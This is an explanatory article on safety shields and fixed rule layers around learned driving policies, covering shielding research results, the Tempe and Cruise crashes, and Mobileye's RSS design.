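Neither paper tested driving, and rain would be difficult for both methods. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the environment doesn't change. If a car has recorded 10,000 stops on dry roads and 100 on wet ones, and the shield's model doesn't include the weather, its estimate of stopping distance will be almost exactly right for dry roads but wrong for wet ones. More data of the same kind would shrink the estimate's margin of error without correcting it for wet roads. Engineers can add the weather to the model, but only if they anticipate that it matters.

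### Road users the car can't see

A shield with a perfect model can still fail if it has the wrong information about the current traffic. To handle missing information, the shield in the grid experiments of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* tracks every state that fits what the agent has seen and done so far, and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. If a van hid part of a side road, a cyclist might be behind it, so such a shield would block any action that would be unsafe with a cyclist there.

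Even with the list of possible states, agents without a shield still made unsafe choices. In one task, the agent could use a turn to scan for robots it couldn't see. When the shield blocked two of its directions, the agent scanned, which can rule out some of the possible states and free it to move.

In *Enhancing Safety for Autonomous Agents in Partly Concealed Urban Traffic Environments*, Haritz, Wanke and Liebig (2024) applied a similar idea to simulated city junctions where buildings block the view. They assume that another car is standing at the start of the nearest concealed stretch of road and could pull out at full acceleration. If another road user has priority and the agent's car has almost reached the last point where it can still stop, the shield brakes at 7 m/s².

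They ran 1,000 test episodes on randomly generated roads, each with 30 to 120 other cars and as many pedestrians. The collision rate below is the number of collisions divided by average speed:

| Driver | Shield | Collision rate | Speed relative to first driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules based on time to collision | No | 5.0 | 100% |
| Same, but cautious at blocked junctions | No | 2.43 | 87% |
| Accelerates whenever below 50 km/h | Yes | 0.13 | 95% |
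| Car-following formula | Yes | 0.09 | 95% |
| Learned on large random road networks | Yes | 0.10 | 82% |
| Learned on one small road network | Yes | 0.05 | 83% |

The third driver only accelerates to 50 km/h and holds that speed, yet with the shield it had a collision rate about 95% lower than the cautious rule-based driver's. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the shield and its imaginary cars, and little from learning. The comparison doesn't include a learned driver without a shield, so we can't tell how much the learned driver depends on the shield. Haritz and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to other simulated cars.

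A shield that assumes a hidden car is standing still can underestimate how soon the car will arrive. A car 20 metres from the junction takes 3.7 seconds to reach it when accelerating from rest at 3 m/s², but 1.4 seconds if it is already moving at 50 km/h. Haritz and colleagues point out that their method needs correct predictions of other drivers' turns, speeds and distances, which would take a lot of effort to obtain on a real road.

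### Information that arrives late

Sensing and computing take time, so a shield always works from slightly old information. Suppose the information is half a second old, and the agent's car travels 10 metres in that time. In the worst case, the lead car began braking just after the measurement. The measured gap must then be at least 61.3 metres instead of 51.3, or the agent's car may already be too close.

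*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) presents shields that account for delayed observations. The shield starts from the last state it received, computes every state that could have followed from the actions already under way, and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. In the paper's CARLA tests, each step lasts half a second and a pedestrian can move 1 metre per step in any direction, so with a three-step delay the pedestrian could be anywhere within 3 metres of the last observed position.

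The shields were tested on a more reckless version of CARLA's built-in driver, not on a learning agent. The shielded car avoided collisions at a junction in every case tested. With longer delays, the car braked earlier, and the shield switched on and off several times in one approach because the worst case it had prepared for often didn't happen. Computing the shield for the junction took 13 seconds for a delay of one step and 167 seconds for a delay of three.

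A separate grid task, in which a robot collects treasures while avoiding a child who chases it, shows the effect on performance. The figures are averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps:

| Delay | Treasures collected | Shield interventions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 step | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 steps | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 steps | 26.8 | 122.0 |

The robot stayed safe by keeping further away from the child's last known position, which lowered its score by more than a third. These shields rely on a known maximum delay, and a single message delayed any longer breaks the guarantee.

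### A wrong label, and the crash in Tempe

If a car's software mislabels an object that its sensors have detected, the safety logic may wrongly predict how the object will move. This happened before a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

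The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. But Smart Cities Dive reported from the investigation that the software kept switching her label between vehicle, pedestrian and "other", and couldn't predict her path. *Blind Spot*, a short account of the crash, adds that each change reset the tracking, so the system didn't recognise that she was moving into the car's path. The design also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn’t Designed to See Jaywalkers*.

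The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 40 miles per hour, or about 18 metres per second. It took another second to alert the safety driver that the car was slowing down. By a rough calculation that ignores the time the brakes take to build up force, braking at 7 m/s² as soon as the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed to about 4 metres per second. If the same braking had started a second later, the car would have hit her at about 16 metres per second.

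Two other systems might have braked harder. Uber's developers had disabled their own emergency braking because it behaved erratically, and Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking did not operate while the computer was driving. Fortune (2019) reported that the safety driver, the only remaining safeguard, was watching a video. Uber claimed to the investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

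The crash shows why a safety check shouldn't depend entirely on the label the software gives an object. A shield could treat any unidentified object near the road as able to move into the car's path at walking speed, and keep its record of the object's movement when the label changes. The car would then also brake for many objects that never move. The crash isn't evidence about reinforcement learning itself, because the findings concern perception, fixed safety logic and the human driver, and no one was testing a shield around a learning agent.

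### Too cautious to drive

Suppose a self-driving car needs four seconds to turn across the oncoming lane, and a bend hides the road beyond 70 metres. The shield assumes that another car just out of sight may be approaching at the speed limit of 15 metres per second. That car would cover 60 metres in four seconds, so the turn is safe if the visible road is empty.

If the shield also assumes that the hidden driver might accelerate at 2 m/s², the distance rises to 76 metres and the shield blocks the turn. Because the bend doesn't move, the shield will block the turn at every later step too, and the car could wait forever on an empty road. To an onlooker, the car would look the same as one whose agent stays still because of a large collision penalty, although here the agent may be proposing to turn at every step.

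The assumptions become more restrictive the further ahead the shield looks. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) give the example of an obstacle that can move one cell per step on a grid. After three steps it could be in any of 25 cells, more than half of the 36 or 49 cells in their test grids.

A car can also get stuck when the shield's only response is to stop. In one of their experiments, Jin and colleagues placed an obstacle on a route that an agent had already learned to follow across a grid. Without a shield, the agent hit the obstacle. When a shield replaced each unsafe move with a stop, the agent proposed the same move at every step and never reached its goal.

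Their alternative uses a model of the grid to simulate the agent's possible next few steps with the shield active, then temporarily updates the agent's estimates of how good each move is. When the shield checked only the current move, the agent circled in a small loop. With one step of lookahead, the agent reached the goal by a route averaging 6% longer than the shortest, and with two steps, 5% longer. The computation took 1.15 and 1.76 seconds per move, respectively, which is much too slow for a car.

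Stopping is sometimes the best response. In another grid, where a closed gate opened at the third step, the agent with the simple shield waited at the gate and finished in the shortest possible time, while the agent with one step of lookahead took about 6% longer. If the gate had stayed shut until the seventh step or later, going around it would have been quicker. Jin and colleagues' claim to find the best route applies only to stationary obstacles, not to traffic.

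Engineers can also include the destination in the safety rule. The shields in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* block moves into dead ends as well as dangerous moves, because a shield that only avoids danger can block every action. But even these shields can't make the agent head for its destination. In one task, an agent moving at random reached its target in about 1% of episodes without a shield and only 8% with one.

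### When no action is safe

If a shield uses action projection and no safe action exists, its optimisation problem has no solution and is called *infeasible*. The barrier function described earlier for a two-second gap can cause this, because it may require the car to brake at 7.5 m/s² or more when its brakes can guarantee only 4 m/s².

A common remedy is to let the shield break its own limit by an amount s, called the slack, and to penalise that amount. If the agent proposes +1 m/s², the shield chooses the acceleration â that minimises

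(â − 1)² + w × s², subject to â ≤ −7.5 + s and â ≥ −4

With a weight w of 100, the answer is −4 m/s², the hardest braking available. With a weight of 0.5, it is only −1.8 m/s², because the shield then weights closeness to the agent's proposal too heavily. The shield's designer therefore has to choose the size of a penalty, much as a reward designer does. A simpler solution is to switch to full braking whenever the problem is infeasible.

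Approximations in the model can also leave a shield with no action it can permit. Rounding errors occasionally caused this in CARLA tests with pedestrians, where Cano Córdoba and colleagues rounded the car's position and speed to a grid of values. The car never broke the safety rule in these tests, but the safety proof doesn't cover states with no permitted action.

A probabilistic shield cannot enforce its risk limit when every available action exceeds it. In that case, Brorholt and colleagues' shield allows any action whose risk is within 1 percentage point of the lowest available. Their default version relied mainly on this fallback during the first 1,000 episodes, before the shield had any data. A shield with a nominal 5% limit can therefore leave that limit unenforced for much of an agent's early training.

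Projection makes these situations more likely, because it keeps returning the car to the edge of the safe set. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second and the agent always proposes accelerating. The shield lets the agent's car close in until the gap is about 40.4 metres, the minimum under the model. On the wet road, the true minimum is 58.8 metres, so the car is about 18 metres too close. A car that normally keeps a gap of 60 metres would be safe despite the model's error.

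Jin and colleagues warn that intervening only at the last moment can also make a vehicle oscillate near the safety limit. The agent moves towards the limit, the shield pushes it back, and the agent proposes the same action again. Their shield therefore intervenes earlier, when the agent's policy would become unsafe within the next few steps. An intervention penalty can also help.

The shield can also choose replacement actions that leave a larger safety margin. Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried two methods. The first picks the action that leads to states the most steps away from an unsafe one. The second picks the action that leads to states that would stay safe under the longest delay. In the treasure task without delay, the shield intervened 90.9 times per game with the first method and 85.0 times with the second. With a delay of three steps, the two were almost equal because they usually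 chose the same action. The first method takes less computation.

### Rules that leave something out

A shield enforces only the rules it has. The safe-distance rule for car-following covers only the car ahead, so any braking of at least 4 m/s² satisfies it. Suppose the shielded car and a car 15 m behind it are both travelling at 20 m/s, and the driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the shield brakes at 4 m/s², the car behind stops in time, but if it brakes at 8 m/s², the car behind hits it after 2.2 seconds, with a speed difference of about 10 m/s.

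A shield that replaces the chosen action with full braking can cause a rear-end crash when gentler braking would have been enough, even if the driver behind is at fault. Projection would avoid such a crash by braking no harder than necessary. Engineers could also add a rule that limits braking to 5 m/s² when someone is close behind. But if avoiding the car ahead requires 6 m/s², no action satisfies both rules, so the engineers have to decide in advance which rule takes priority.

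A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows a different gap in the rules. Fortune (2024) reported that another car hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then classified the crash as a side impact and pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet (about 6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

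Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the cause. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before the first collision. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three later errors. The car failed to detect where the pedestrian was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Together, these errors led the car to keep driving instead of making an emergency stop.

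Cruise paid for the investigation, and outsiders can check only part of it. Koopman (2024), who analysed the crash from the published report, notes that the report's 86-page technical section is redacted. Like the Tempe crash, this one shows nothing about reinforcement learning, because the errors Exponent identified were in perception and in the car's fixed response to a collision.

Pulling over after a minor side impact is sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but it is dangerous when someone is under the car. The rule was safe only if the car had classified the collision correctly, and the car moved without checking. A stricter rule could forbid the car to move after a collision until it has located every pedestrian it was tracking beforehand. Cars following that rule would sometimes block a road after a harmless bump, or stay where another driver may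 hit them.

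## How do driving systems combine learning with fixed safety rules?

A driving system can use learning for decisions that are hard to write as rules, such as whether to merge ahead of another car, and use fixed rules for the limits it must never cross. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed such a division in 2016. Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance systems, now describes a similar division in its products. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, co-wrote the 2016 paper.

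### A learned policy and an unlearned planner

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took collision avoidance out of the learned policy because a penalty large enough to make accidents very rare would also make the reward too noisy to learn from. Their policy outputs what they call *Desires* rather than an acceleration or a steering angle. These are a target speed, a lateral position on the road, and a label for each nearby vehicle: "give way", "take way" (go first) or "offset" (keep a distance).

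A planner that involves no learning turns the Desires into a trajectory of ten positions, one for each tenth of the next second. It scores every possible trajectory by how badly it fits the Desires, then picks the one with the lowest score that satisfies the hard constraints. For example, the car must stay on the roadway, and it must not come close to a point that another vehicle will occupy at almost the same time.

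For speed, the cost is the squared difference between the desired and actual speed, added up over the steps. For a vehicle labelled "take way", it depends on when each car reaches the place where their paths meet:

cost = 0.5 − (other car's arrival time − own arrival time), but never below zero

The cost is zero if the agent's car arrives at least half a second earlier. "Give way" swaps the two arrival times. The planner multiplies each cost by a weight and adds the results.

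This approach gives the fixed part of the system more information than action projection does, because action projection starts from a single proposed action. The planner receives a target speed, a target lane and an order of priority, so if the constraints rule out the best-scoring trajectory, it can pick another that still fits the same plan.

### One merge, from decision to trajectory

The paper's example is a double merge, where traffic arrives from the left and the right and some cars on each side need to cross to the other. A car that fails to merge in time ends up on the wrong side of the junction. At 16 metres per second, a car covers the 300-metre approach and the 100-metre merging area in 25 seconds and makes 250 decisions, at ten per second.

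With eight other cars nearby, the three labels alone allow 6,561 combinations. The policy therefore makes a series of smaller choices, which form an *options graph*. Suppose the car is in lane 2 and needs to reach lane 3, where car A is slightly ahead and car B slightly behind. The traffic in this example is invented, but the choices and costs come from the paper.

1. The policy recognises that the car is in the merging area and chooses to change lane. It then picks "go", which sets the desired position to the centre of lane 3.
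2. It keeps the current speed, labels A "give way" and labels B "take way".
3. The planner compares trajectories. One moves towards lane 3 and reaches B's path 0.3 seconds before B does, which costs 0.2. Its ten positions are half a lane from the target on average, which costs another 5 if the planner measures distance in lane widths. Staying in lane 2 avoids B but costs 10. With equal weights, the planner starts the merge.
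4. B speeds up, and its predicted path now reaches the same place only 0.1 seconds after the agent's car. The constraint rules out the merging trajectory, however low its cost, and the planner keeps the car in lane 2.
5. The policy can now choose "push", which aims for the line between the lanes to encourage B to make room, or "stay", which keeps to lane 2. If B drops back, it can choose "go" again.

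The policy first learned from recordings of human drivers and then trained in a simulator against copies of itself. Its reward depended on whether the merge succeeded, how smooth it was and how comfortable it was for the other drivers. The options graph also made learning less noisy. For instance, once the policy has chosen "go", the algorithm can evaluate its choice of labels using the next 2 to 3 seconds, or 20 to 30 decisions instead of 250.

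The half-second margin in this design is a preference that the planner can weigh against speed or position. The planner must satisfy the constraints, but they rely on a prediction of B's path and cover only one second. A car at 16 metres per second that brakes at 8 m/s² needs two seconds to stop, so a trajectory can satisfy both constraints and still leave the car too close to avoid a crash. The safe-distance formula that the same researchers published in 2017 addresses both weaknesses by using worst-case behaviour for the other car and including the full stopping distance.

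Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call their merge a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment because it used proprietary software and data. They published videos of it but no crash counts or comparison with other methods.

### Mobileye's test cars and products

By 2018, test cars were using this design. Mobileye (2018) described a fleet in which reinforcement learning had trained the part of the system that proposes actions, with the aim of assertive, smooth and human-like driving. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the rules that include the safe-distance formula, limited those actions. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* describes RSS as a deterministic layer, separate from the AI that makes the decisions.

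Customers' cars now use the same rules. SuperVision, Mobileye's most advanced system on the market, can change lanes and turn at junctions, but the driver must keep watching the road. Mobileye states in its annual report for 2025 that RSS constrains SuperVision's driving decisions and that the company had delivered more than 350,000 of these systems by the end of that year. It lists reinforcement learning in simulation separately, among its newest innovations, so the delivery figure doesn't show how many cars on the road use a policy trained that way.

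Mobileye Drive, the company's system for driverless vehicles, was still in development, testing and validation, according to the same annual report. In January 2026, Shashua expected MOIA, Volkswagen's ride-sharing company, to remove the safety drivers from its robotaxis during the year.

On Mobileye's *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Earnings Call*, Shashua said the company trains its driving policy through self-play, because a car's actions change what other road users do and even a large fleet could not record enough of these interactions. He said Mobileye's simulators can produce a billion hours of driving overnight. That would be about 12 times the 9,500 years of driving in a full Gigaflow run, though the two companies may count hours differently, and Shashua was speaking to investors.

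Shashua did not say in his prepared remarks what the reward contains or whether it includes a collision penalty. An older page, Mobileye's *Driving Policy*, mentions "rewarding good behavior and punishing bad behavior" in simulation, which could include a collision penalty but doesn't confirm one. A job advertisement, Mobileye's *Reinforcement Learning Researcher (CTO Team)*, lists reward design among the duties and describes early-stage projects in which reinforcement learning complements classical planning where deterministic methods fall short.

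Shashua also gave the example of a police officer who stands in the road and signals that the way ahead is closed. The safety layer keeps the car from hitting the officer, but it gives the car no reason to wait or take another route instead of driving past. A slower AI model that interprets images and language has to supply that reason. *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) reports that the slower model changes the priorities the planner uses to compute trajectories but doesn't steer or brake. The Desires played a similar role in 2016.

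### What a target of zero accidents covers

Mobileye aims for a driving policy that never causes an accident, but this holds only under the assumptions built into Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The company gives the example of a residential street with parked cars on both sides, where a child might run out at any moment. A car that allowed for every possibility would drive very slowly and block the street.

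The assumptions greatly affect how fast a car can drive. Suppose a car responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². If it must be able to stop for a child who appears 10 metres ahead, it can drive at up to 33 km/h. If the child might appear 5 metres ahead, the car has to slow to 21 km/h.

Mobileye counts perception errors separately. To reduce them, the company uses one subsystem with cameras and another with radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). It argues that the chance of both subsystems missing a critical object is the product of their individual chances of missing it. If each missed one object in 1,000, both would miss the same object once in a million.

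That calculation assumes the two subsystems' errors are independent. If a tenth of each subsystem's misses had a shared cause, such as heavy spray, both would miss the same object about once in 10,000 objects, a hundred times as often as calculated. Two subsystems are still much better than one, but engineers can't measure the benefit by testing each of them alone.

In a September company article, Mobileye (2026) calls RSS foundational to its safety architecture for cars. The company also continues to develop the learned side, and describes software that finds rare situations in which the system does badly and generates similar ones for training. This is a version of the oversampling discussed earlier.

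### Other companies

Einride, which operates electric lorries without a driver's cab, published a voluntary safety self-assessment in 2026. According to a summary in AutoConnectedCar's *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2026), the lorries combine machine-learning navigation with a deterministic safety component. The summary doesn't mention reinforcement learning, so the system may have learned to navigate another way, such as by imitating human drivers.

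In January 2026, Nvidia launched Alpamayo, an open learned model that other companies can build on. *NVIDIA's Driving Model Poses a Challenge to Mobileye* (Schweiger, 2026) describes it as a planning and decision-making layer for future driving systems. A carmaker could in principle put a fixed safety check after Alpamayo, as with any learned policy.

### A shield on a small physical car

Academic researchers have tested shields in settings more demanding than a grid, and in one case on hardware. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) combines reachability analysis with action projection. The shield calculates the reachable positions for all possible actions at once and tracks which action leads where, so it can work out which actions to exclude. The safe actions may fall into separate groups, such as passing on the left and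 passing on the right, so the optimiser has to compare the groups.

The physical test used an F1tenth car, a model racing car about half a metre long, with lidar and a top speed of 0.5 metres per second. The researchers first recorded how the real car moved to find limits for its disturbances and measurement errors. They trained the agent without the shield on four maps that resembled the test course. On the real course, the car hit an obstacle without the shield, but avoided it and reached its goal when the shield was on.

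This shows that the method can run on a real vehicle, but two drives past one obstacle are too few to estimate a crash rate. The low speed also made the computing delay less of a problem. The optimiser took 0.14 seconds on average to find a safe action, and the small car moved at most 7 centimetres in that time, whereas a car at 20 metres per second would move 2.8 metres.

### Two thousand traffic scenarios

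Kochdumper and colleagues also tested the shield in simulation, on 2,000 traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of test problems for automated cars. The agent drove a simulated BMW 320i. The shield accounted for every movement that the traffic rules allow other road users to make, so it did not cover drivers who break those rules.

| | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
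| Without shield | 10 (0.5%) | 1,907 (95.35%) |
| With shield | 0 | 1,925 (96.25%) |

In one scenario, the unshielded agent changed lanes too early and hit a lorry beside it. With the shield, it waited a little longer, changed lanes and reached its goal. Across all the scenarios, the agent reached its goal 18 more times with the shield, so the shield did not make it too cautious to arrive. Avoided collisions can account for at most 10 of those extra arrivals.

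The proof alone doesn't guarantee the collision-free test results, because the basic shield guarantees safety only for the period it calculates, which was 0.8 seconds in these scenarios. A car at 20 metres per second travels 16 metres in that time but needs 25 metres to stop, even when braking at 8 m/s². Kochdumper and colleagues suggest extending the guarantee with a backup planner or a safe stop at the end of every plan. By the rule of three, 2,000 scenarios without a collision support a collision rate below 0.15% in similar scenarios.

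### Valet parking

Automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself through a car park, is an easier setting for a shield. A car travelling at 2 metres per second can stop within half a metre if it brakes at 4 m/s², so the shield doesn't have to check far ahead. But pedestrians walk close to the car in all directions, and a shield designed for the worst-case movement of each one could keep the car from moving.

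The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* uses a probabilistic shield with a safety model of a car and a pedestrian. The car is a digital twin (a detailed simulated copy) of a vehicle called the Simrod. The shield uses a simplified model of the car, which the thesis first checks against the detailed simulation.

The thesis compares the shield with automatic emergency braking, which many new cars already have. This is a more useful baseline than an unprotected car because a carmaker would want to know what a shield adds to the brakes it already sells. The pedestrians and the car park are simulated, so the comparison can't show how well the probabilities match how people walk around real parked cars.

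### When crashes cost nothing

Krasowski observes that researchers train and evaluate agents for autonomous vehicles mainly in simulation, because an agent that explores at random cannot be guaranteed to be safe. A simulated crash harms nobody, so a shield is worth the computing time in simulated training only if it helps the agent learn faster or prepares it to drive with the same shield later.

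Krasowski reports that her shielded agents typically learned at least as fast as agents that received safety information through the reward. In a simulated drone task, Kochdumper and colleagues found that the shielded agent needed 400,000 training steps, while an agent with a penalty for breaking the limits needed 2 million. An agent with neither also needed 400,000, so the shield avoided the delay that came with the penalty but didn't itself speed up learning.

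The task made it hard to enforce the limits with a penalty, because part of the path the drone had to follow lay inside the forbidden area. The agent lost reward whether it left the path or broke the limits, and it still broke the limits after training. The researchers show results for only one agent of this kind, so a different penalty might have worked better.

The drone tests also provide some evidence that training with a shield prepares an agent to use one in deployment. After training, two agents flew with the shield on. Both stayed within the limits, but the one that had trained with the shield flew more smoothly. Training with the shield may not always be necessary, however, since the agents in the car tests trained without one and still drove well when it was added afterwards.

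Computing time can determine whether a designer uses the full shield during training or adds it afterward. In the CommonRoad scenarios, the fastest version of the shield took 0.035 seconds per calculation and made a new plan every 0.4 seconds. A billion hours of simulated driving would require 9 trillion calculations, which would take the study's quad-core computer about 10,000 years. A designer who trains on that scale needs a much faster check, such as the safe-distance formula, or has to add the full shield after training.

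### Training on a physical car

Krasowski also gives a reason to train on real vehicles: no simulator reproduces the world exactly, so an agent trained only in simulation may not reach its full potential. A designer could train the agent in simulation first and then fine-tune it on a car. But the unshielded agent in the CommonRoad test still collided in 0.5% of scenarios after training. At that rate, it would crash about ten times in 2,000 similar situations on real roads during fine-tuning.

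Krasowski and colleagues consider hard guarantees during training essential for safety-critical tasks in the physical world. They see penalties and cost limits as suitable where unsafe actions do little damage. These methods might suit a half-metre model car moving at 0.5 metres per second, but they would not suit a full-size car in traffic.

A shield has to work before the agent has learned anything from the real car, so engineers must measure the car's behaviour in advance, as Kochdumper and colleagues did. Other road users are harder to model because nobody knows what they will do next. A closed track without traffic reduces that problem but also removes the interactions that a driving agent most needs to learn.

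Another option is to make the simulator more like the car. On the January 2026 call, Shashua said that Mobileye uses a model of its perception system's errors when transferring its driving policy to the real world. For instance, if the real system misjudged distances by up to 5%, a simulator could add the same errors so the policy learns to leave more room. This can reduce the need for fine-tuning on a physical car, but a model of perception errors doesn't cover how human drivers respond when the car tries to merge.
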